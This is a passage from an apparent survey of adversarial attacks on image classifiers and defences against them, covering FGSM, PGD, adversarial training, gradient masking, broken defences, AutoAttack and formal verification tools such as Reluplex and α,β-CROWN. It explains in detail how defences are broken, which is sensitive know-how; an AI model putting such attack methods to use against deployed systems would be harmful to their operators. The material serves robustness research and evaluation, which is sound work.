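The margin on the unaltered image is 2. The gradient there shows the margin falling as s rises, so FGSM jumps to s = 1. But the margin at s = 1 is 2 again, so the attack fails. At s = 0.5 the margin is −1 and the network is wrong, and an attack that moves in steps of 0.25 reaches that point in two steps. This is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients are of little use to an attacker.

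Mądry and colleagues saw the same thing in real networks trained on FGSM images at large radii. The networks overfitted to the very restricted set of images that FGSM produces, did badly on ordinary images and had no robustness to attacks with several steps. Researchers call this label leaking, because FGSM uses the true label to calculate the perturbation, and a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. At small radii the loss is often nearly linear over the whole ball, so FGSM finds much the same images as an attack with more steps and is reasonable to train against.

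A network in one-step training may resist multi-step attacks for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then quickly lose nearly all of that resistance, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. This is called catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares remedies on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Adding random noise before the single step gave 22.68% adversarial accuracy at 8/255, close to the 23.78% from training with ten steps. At 32/255, the noisy one-step method fell to 0.00%, while ten-step training kept 4.13%.

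### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and returns to the ball after each step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The projection Π moves any pixel value that has left the ball to the nearest permitted value. If a pixel value of 0.50 may change by 0.03 and a step takes it to 0.54, the projection puts it back to 0.53. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. (It descends on the negative loss.)

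PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball instead of the image itself, which helps in cases like the toy network of the earlier sections. There, FGSM never moved from the centre of the ball of radius 1 around (−0.5, 0), because both ReLUs are off at that point. If PGD starts at (0.2, 0.4) with α = 0.25, h1 is on, and the loss rises as x1 and x2 increase. The first step moves to (0.45, 0.65). The second would reach (0.70, 0.90), but x1 may not exceed 0.5, so the projection gives (0.5, 0.9). The third ends at (0.5, 1), where the margin is 2, the minimum for this ball.

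PGD reaches the true minimum from only seven starts in sixteen. In half of the ball both ReLUs are off, and PGD does not move from a start there. From another sixteenth of the ball, where both ReLUs are on, PGD increases x1 to 0.5 and then stops at a margin of 2.5. The chance that ten independent starts all miss the true minimum is (9/16)^10, or about 0.3%. Careful evaluations therefore report the number of restarts as well as the number of steps.

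### Training on the attack

Adversarial training in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it runs the attack inside the training loop:

1. Take a small batch of training images and add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the images back into their balls.
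4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times without changing the weights.
5. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the finished images with respect to the weights, and change the weights to lower that loss.

The attack took 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. One random start per image was enough, because each image gets a new start every time training returns to it. The method takes a lot of compute, since every attack step needs its own backpropagation pass. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with ten attack steps takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

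The worst image in the ball changes whenever the weights do, so it isn't obvious that step 5 lowers the worst loss. Danskin's theorem justifies the step when the loss is smooth, because the gradient at the worst image, with that image held fixed, then gives a direction in which the worst loss falls. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since ReLU networks aren't smooth and PGD finds the worst image only approximately, but in the experiments the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

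Mądry and colleagues also examined whether PGD comes close to finding the worst image. For several test images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that there might be isolated maxima with a much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find. The handwritten eight from the first section is an example, since PGD found no misclassified version of it but exhaustive search did.

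### What the trained networks withstood

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the same MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, which FGSM cut to 6.4%. The strongest PGD attack on MNIST used 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, and the strongest on CIFAR-10 used 20 steps. On CIFAR-10, testing with FGSM alone would have made the network look ten points more robust than testing with PGD did. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy more on CIFAR-10, where a network of the same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

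The size of the network strongly affected how well adversarial training worked. In experiments on MNIST that repeatedly doubled the size of a tiny convolutional network, the smallest networks trained against PGD gave the same class for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate classifiers. Larger networks reached a lower loss on the attacked images. A robust classifier can need a much more complicated boundary because it has to separate the boxes around the points, not just the points themselves.

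Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found the effect in individual images. For each of several network designs, they trained 60 networks using six methods of robust training and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a compact design, and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10, a much larger one, or 18% and 3% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If a larger network learns an image, the image itself can't be the reason a smaller one fails. Lee and Chung still describe adversarial training as the most effective empirical defence, but they point to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising.

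### Large logits and vanishing gradients

Many other defences took less computation than adversarial training and seemed to work better. Defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in 2015, was one of the first that stronger attacks broke. The defender trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first's class probabilities instead of the plain labels. While training both networks, the defender divides the logits by a large number T before turning them into probabilities. After training, the defender leaves out this division, so the final network's logits are roughly T times as large as usual. On MNIST, the method appeared to cut an attack's success rate from about 95% to 0.5%.

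Large logits are enough to explain this. Take the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the first section and multiply them by 100. The prediction is the same, but the probability of the strongest rival is now e^(−200), or about 10^(−87), which a computer working in single precision rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss:

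$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

If the true class has probability p_y = 1, the gradient is zero, and an attack that follows it doesn't change the image.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by working with the logits. One of their loss functions is essentially the largest rival logit minus the true one. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes the gradient of this loss 100 times larger without changing its direction. Like Szegedy and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that would fool the network. Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried, on networks trained with or without distillation.

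The same error turned up in later defences. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An attack using the cross-entropy loss lowered the accuracy only to 79.67%, because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, and a wider set of attacks reduced the accuracy to 40.22%.

### Seven defences from one conference

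In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. These were all the accepted defences claimed to withstand an attacker who knows the network, except two with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the way the defence is built. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

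| Defence | Obstacle to the attacker | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Steps with no gradient | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Steps with no gradient | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations such as image quilting (ImageNet) | Steps with no gradient, randomness | over 60% | 0% |
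| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Gradients that vanish in a very long calculation | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. It was meant to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the string, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

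To get past such steps, Athalye and colleagues run the network forwards unchanged and replace the awkward step with a smooth approximation only when they calculate the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation. It is simplest for defences that clean up the image before classifying it, because the cleaned image resembles the original and the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing. If a defence rounds every pixel value to one decimal place, for example, the gradient through the rounding is zero, but an attacker who ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient still learns which way to change each pixel. Rounding can even help the attack. A pixel value of 0.53 normally becomes 0.5, but after a change of 0.03 it becomes 0.6, so the network receives a change of 0.1.

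Attackers broke some randomised defences by averaging over the randomness. One defence resized each image by a random amount, so that a perturbation calculated for one size may fail at another. Its designers tried an attack on a small, fixed set of sizes and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. Another defence randomly switched off neurons, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging over ten draws per step was enough to break it.

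The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest image a generative model can produce. The attack succeeded on 45% of images. "Completely" also slightly overstates the results against PixelDefend, which kept 9% accuracy, and a detection method that kept 5% and whose inventors said they hadn't meant it as a defence.

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients: one-step attacks do better than iterative ones, attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger radius doesn't increase the success rate, and an unlimited radius doesn't bring it to 100%. The original tests of thermometer encoding already showed the second sign. Images made to fool a different network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, whereas the supposedly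 stronger direct attack left it at 80%.

Other researchers soon began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake, because a defence can obfuscate its gradients without showing any of the five signs. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the signs might not catch every case.

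### Thirteen more, after better tests

By 2020, nearly every paper proposing a defence tested it with an adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed specifically for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen recent defences from major conferences to cover a range of ideas. Using existing techniques, they reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below what had been claimed, and found that most added no robustness.

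A defence called k-winners-take-all masks gradients on purpose. It replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps only the largest outputs in a layer, here the top 10%, and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, and the logits jump. Between jumps the loss is roughly flat. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction, they saw many jumps within changes of 0.1%, so the gradient at any point describes the loss only in a tiny region around that point.

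The designers claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a version with adversarial training. They had run attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts, and had also used images transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, which they regarded as the strongest attack available without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues note that transferred images usually succeed less than half the time. Their own attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which smooths out the jumps and leaves the general slope. After 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0.16%. The attack takes about two million gradient calculations per image, but a defence isn't more robust just because attacking it takes more computation.

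Some of the other evaluations had used a loss that didn't match the attacker's goal. One detector rejected images whose logits changed too much under random noise. PGD makes the network extremely confident in the wrong class, while attacks that look for the smallest change end up right beside the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the answer. The detector caught both kinds of attack, and its designers claimed a 71.4% detection rate. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted the attacked image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these images, and none after the attack also averaged over the noise.

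Complexity hid some of the flaws. One classifier combined three networks, four scores and heavy randomness. It gave wrong answers to 5–10% of unaltered images by chance, so an attacker could submit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. Another defence ended by exponentiating its outputs and taking the logarithm, which changes nothing mathematically but makes the gradients unstable. The attack worked once Tramèr and colleagues removed that step.

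### Why adversarial training held up

Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences from 2018 and couldn't weaken two of them, both forms of adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under these attacks, in line with the original claim. The accuracy claimed for the other defence was much lower, about 16% against perturbations half as large.

Adversarial training held up partly because it adds nothing to the finished network, so an attacker has no rounding or randomness to work around and can still use the gradients. The attack used in training was also close in strength to the ones that came later, which wasn't true of the defences that combined adversarial training with an obstacle for the attacker. The designers of thermometer encoding had trained against an attack that worked poorly on the encoding, and the network's 30% accuracy under attack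 was well below what adversarial training achieves alone. With k-winners-take-all, accuracy under attack fell to almost zero. If the attack used in training rarely finds the images that fool the network, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

Mądry and colleagues had also published their networks and invited others to attack them. Years of failed attacks are better evidence of robustness than a few tests by a defence's own designers, though still not a proof. Even a real gain in robustness may be narrow. Athalye and colleagues point out that training on ℓ∞ attacks gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

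### AutoAttack

The broken defences had different flaws, but researchers would have found many of them sooner if everyone had run the same strong tests. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to be a standard test of this kind. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers don't have to tune it and can't weaken it through poor tuning.

Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout, and its results depend heavily on that choice. The new version starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits:

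$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is −2/3 both for the logits 4, 2 and 1 and for 400, 200 and 100, so scaling up the logits, the trick that protected defensive distillation, has no effect. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target nine rival classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using varied attacks matters because a single attack can greatly overestimate robustness. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% under the attack with the scale-free loss.

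Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8 of them. The ranking also changed, with one CIFAR-10 defence falling from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, far below the 44.04% of the network by Mądry and colleagues. That network and their MNIST network, which kept 88.50%, were both within two points of their 2017 accuracies.

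AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the ranking's standard tool.

### The best scores and what they cost

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 98 networks that RobustBench listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their average adversarial accuracy was 53.44%. The best, a very large network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, had 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, which has the same basic design and an adversarial accuracy of about 74%.)

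The record has therefore risen by about 31 points since the work of Mądry and colleagues, measured with the same attack. Changes to the training loop account for little of this. Bartoldson and colleagues still attack each image with PGD, in ten steps of 2/255 instead of seven. They use a newer loss, TRADES, which balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, and they average the weights during training. The scale of training changed far more. Their best network trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 times the number of real training images, made by generative models that imitate CIFAR-10. The training took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. The two previous records were 70.69% and 71.07%, and the network that set the first had also been trained on large numbers of synthetic pictures.

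To separate the contributions of size and data, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted the loss with the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The exponents α and β are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones. If the resemblance is close, extra computing power is best used to enlarge the network and the data at about the same rate, but if it is poor, more of that power should go into the network. The gains therefore come from better generative models as well as from larger networks and more data. Careful planning also helped, as a network a third of the size of the earlier record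 holder gained about one point with the same computing budget.

The formula predicts that adversarial accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching even that level would take about 10^30 operations, a billion times as many as the best network used, so Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress depends on better algorithms and network designs.

They also showed people the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network. In this small study, human accuracy levelled off near 90% as well, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer looked like its original class. A change of 8/255 is usually faint, but an attack on a robust network can use it to alter the object's visible shape. The label is then arguably wrong, so a perfect score on this benchmark would not be a sensible goal.

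### What a failed attack leaves open

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Against the k-winners-take-all defence, its four attacks together left an accuracy of 18.50%. Square Attack did best of the four, and FAB found no adversarial examples. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues built for this defence left 0.16%. The two groups may not have tested exactly the same trained network, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 18 points. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

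The figure of 75.28% is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because another attack might succeed on images where this one failed. Establishing a lower limit requires proofs, however many attacks fail, and Mao and colleagues couldn't obtain them for their PGD-trained networks.

Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that its designers had trained so that a verifier could prove its robustness. At ε = 0.3, the proofs covered 93.32% of the test images. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, the highest of any MNIST network they tested at that radius. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between these two figures, which differ by 64 of the 10,000 test images.

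## Exact verification of a trained network

In Gowal and colleagues' example, PGD searched the ball around a handwritten eight and missed an image that the network classified as a "two", but exhaustive search found it. If pixel values can be any real numbers, the ball contains infinitely many images, but the search could still cover all of it because a ReLU network consists of a finite number of linear pieces.

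### One linear piece at a time

A ReLU is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The images that produce a given pattern of states form a region with flat sides, because each ReLU adds the linear condition that its input is at least zero or at most zero. Finding the lowest margin in such a region is a linear program, which means minimising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves linear programs quickly, even with thousands of variables.

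The toy network has two ReLUs and therefore four patterns. The ball of radius 1 around (0, 0) is a square, and its diagonals cut it into four triangles, one for each pattern.

| h1 | h2 | Part of the square | h1 + h2 | Largest value | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | right-hand triangle | 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 | 1.5 |
| active | inactive | top triangle | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) | 1.5 |
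| inactive | active | bottom triangle | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) | 1.5 |
| inactive | inactive | left-hand triangle | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

The triangles cover the whole square, so the four results together prove the network robust on this ball.

A ReLU is undecided if it could be in either state somewhere in the ball. With n undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2^n patterns, so 300 undecided ReLUs could require up to about 2 × 10^90 linear programs.

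### Why no fast method is known

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete when it is posed as deciding whether any input within given limits makes a ReLU network produce an output within given limits. If such an input exists, running the network on it confirms the answer. NP-complete problems are the hardest of the problems whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem without its running time growing very rapidly as the cases get larger.

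The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Write q1, q2 and q3 for the three conditions in a clause, with 1 for a condition that holds and 0 for one that doesn't. A single ReLU can then check the clause:

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

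The value of y is 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for all n clauses, and the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. Because a network's inputs can lie between 0 and 1, three conditions at one third each would make a clause count as true, so the full construction adds ReLUs that keep every input very close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT, which nobody has found.

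The theorem is about the worst case. A trained image classifier may be much easier to verify than a network built from a puzzle, and all the practical methods rely on this.

### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues created Reluplex by adapting the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts with values that may violate some of the variables' limits and repairs the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives every ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It repairs these mismatches as it would a violated limit. It splits the problem into two, with the ReLU active in one half and inactive in the other, only after repairing the same ReLU five times.

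As it searches, Reluplex tightens the limits on each variable, which can fix the state of a ReLU without a split. On the toy network, these limits settle the question without any splits. A misclassified input would need a margin of zero or less, so h1 + h2 would have to be at least 3.5. Neither neuron can exceed 2, so each would have to be at least 1.5, which means both ReLUs would be active. But h1 + h2 would then equal 2·x1, which is at most 2, so no such input exists.

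Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex mainly on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that gives turning advice for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, such as distance and speed, and 300 ReLUs. They first tried general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours each. The best solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

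Harder properties took far longer to check. Reluplex took about eight hours to prove that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in a certain situation with an intruder directly ahead. Another property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. After 11 hours, it also found a real error in one network, which gave advice inconsistent with the lookup table it was meant to replace.

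Katz and colleagues also tested robustness in the ℓ∞ ball around five inputs to one of the networks. For the slowest input, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and about four hours at 0.1. A larger ball usually leaves more ReLUs undecided. Still, Reluplex split on far fewer than all 300 ReLUs. Its deepest chain of splits averaged at most 69 on any of the properties, and splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed all the others.

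Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers because exact fractions would have been too slow, and this leaves a small doubt about its proofs. It checks the accumulated error regularly, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, expressed the whole problem in a form that existing software accepts. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU with input z and output h, and suppose that z lies between a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u. The encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

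$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l(1-a).$$

If a = 0, the third inequality forces h to 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the fourth inequality gives h ≤ z, so h = z and z ≥ 0. The variable a therefore indicates whether the ReLU is active. For h1 in the toy network, l is −2 and u is 2, so the last two conditions are h1 ≤ 2a and h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − a). The solver usually begins by letting each a take any value from 0 to 1, which gives a linear relaxation, and then fixes these variables at 0 or 1 where the relaxation is too loose.

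The limits l and u have a large effect on speed. In one test, Tjeng and colleagues replaced each pair with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, and the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 77 minutes. Accurate limits take time to calculate, so the verifier starts with a quick estimate. If this already shows that a ReLU can't change state within the ball, the ReLU needs no variable a. Otherwise, the verifier solves a linear program to get better limits. On MNIST, it was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that fools a network.

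Tjeng and colleagues were the first to calculate the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. The table gives their results for a small convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained separately for each radius by an early form of certified training.

| ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Best earlier proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
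| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

PGD missed 27 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1 and 976 at ε = 0.4. The handwritten eight is therefore one of many such cases, which become more common as the ball grows. The earlier proofs had larger errors than PGD at every radius, but in the opposite direction. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was most likely to miss an image when the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the ball.

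### Undecided ReLUs

The number of ReLUs in a network turned out to be a poor guide to how long verification takes. Tjeng and colleagues compared several MNIST networks at ε = 0.1:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Undecided, on average | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, PGD training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
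| Larger convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, a different certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The first two networks have the same architecture, but the one trained on PGD images took nearly 40 times as long to verify. Although 121 undecided ReLUs allow about 3 × 10^36 activation patterns, the solver needed no branching for at least half of the images because the relaxation was enough to decide them.

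The solver could also rule out some rival classes before the main search by showing that their logits stay below another logit over the whole ball. On average, it eliminated between six and seven classes for the first network but only about three for the second, PGD-trained network. The main search therefore had more classes to check for the second network, and they were also harder to check.

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, which had certified training for perturbations of up to 8/255. The solver ran out of time on 0.31% of test images, but the network classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly.

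### Branch and bound

Solving a linear program for every sub-problem is slow, so the fastest verifiers use a cheaper calculation wherever they can. They follow a scheme called branch and bound:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the image is safe.
2. Otherwise, choose an undecided ReLU and split the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive.
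3. Calculate a new bound for each case, and close every case whose bound is positive.
4. Keep splitting the open cases until none is left, an attack finds a misclassified image or time runs out.

On the toy network, the crude relaxation that limits each neuron separately gives a first bound of −0.5. The verifier then splits on h1. If h1 is inactive, h1 is 0, h2 is at most 2 and the margin is at least 1.5, so the verifier can close this case without splitting on h2. If h1 is active, the crude bound is still −0.5, so the verifier splits on h2. With both active, h1 + h2 equals 2·x1, and with only h1 active, it equals x1 + x2. Neither exceeds 2, so the verifier closes both cases. It has closed three cases instead of checking all four activation patterns. The saving can be much larger in a large network, because closing a case with k undecided ReLUs rules out up to 2^k patterns.

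A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the toy network's square at x1 = 0 gives a left half where neither neuron exceeds 1, so the crude bound there is 1.5. Cutting the right half at x2 = 0 gives two pieces with a bound of 0.5 each, which completes the proof. Splitting works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture once would produce 2^3072 pieces.

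The best-known verifier of this type is α,β-CROWN. For each neuron, it calculates linear lower and upper bounds on the neuron's value. An undecided ReLU allows many such bounds. The α stands for adjustable slopes, which the program tunes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound on the margin. The β stands for multipliers that build the conditions of each split, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, into the margin bound. These computations run on graphics processors, usually without a separate linear programming solver. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

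α,β-CROWN had the highest score at the 2021 verification competition, according to an award from VNN-COMP (2021). Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, again list it first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Its developers had added a step that discards parts of a sub-problem already shown to be safe. They say it cut running time by more than half on one problem from control engineering.

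It won again in July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Second place went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT, which splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, came third. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, which discouraged guessing.

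The competition's image classifiers give an idea of what verifiers can attempt. Two CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 and 3.8 million weights, and verifiers had 100 seconds per image. The largest classifier, VGG-16, has 138 million weights, but there were only 18 questions about it, and some allowed changes to only a single pixel. Two vision transformers, a more recent type of classifier, have only about 70,000 weights each. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and the two networks had a clean accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10.

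Rounding also remains a problem. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a tiny amount, so one verifier's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie exactly within the input limits, but still avoided penalising small numerical differences in the network's output.

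### Networks that resist attacks and proofs

Verifiers can be unable to certify adversarially trained networks, even though attacks on these networks often fail. Mao and colleagues used two methods, PGD and a newer variant called EDAC, to train CNN7 networks at two radii each on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at one on Tiny ImageNet. Their branch-and-bound verifier, MN-BaB, could certify none of the first 10 test images for any of the ten networks, with 1,000 seconds for each image.

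The contrast is greatest on MNIST at 0.1, where the PGD-trained network had an adversarial accuracy of 98.97% but a certified accuracy of roughly 0%. The best network with certified training had an adversarial accuracy of 98.58% and a certified accuracy of 98.52%. The PGD-trained network may be just as robust, but its robustness was proved for almost no images.

Ten images are a small sample. If the verifier could certify a quarter of the test set, it would still fail on all ten randomly chosen images about 6% of the time. Such a high share is unlikely, though, because the result was the same for all ten networks. Testing all 10,000 images at up to 1,000 seconds each could have taken 116 days for each MNIST or CIFAR-10 network.

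An image can be safe even when a verifier fails to prove it. On the network with 500 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier reached its time limit on 372 images that a different verifier proved safe. A verifier that relies on a relaxation alone can also greatly underestimate the safe radius. On the small networks where Tjeng and colleagues knew the exact radius, the best such proofs covered less than half of it, so a network robust at 0.1 could be certified only at 0.05.

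Verifiers can still prove robustness for some adversarially trained networks. The small PGD-trained network with 546 undecided ReLUs had a certified accuracy of 92.79% and a true robust accuracy of at most 95.79%. But that network has only two convolutional layers. For harder cases, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) write in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that, despite considerable progress, exact answers often still can't be obtained with a reasonable amount of computation.

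The alternative is to train a network to be easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues suggested penalising undecided ReLUs during training, and Gowal and colleagues report that a later method of this kind achieved some of the best certified accuracies of its time. However, that method gives no useful measure of certified accuracy during training, because a mixed-integer solver produces the proofs afterwards.

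## The first certified defences: training against a convex relaxation

In 2017, several groups began to incorporate robustness proofs into training. The first certified defences replace the highest loss in the ball around each training image with a differentiable upper bound, and train the network to lower that bound. Once the bound for an image is low enough, no attack within the ball can succeed on that image.

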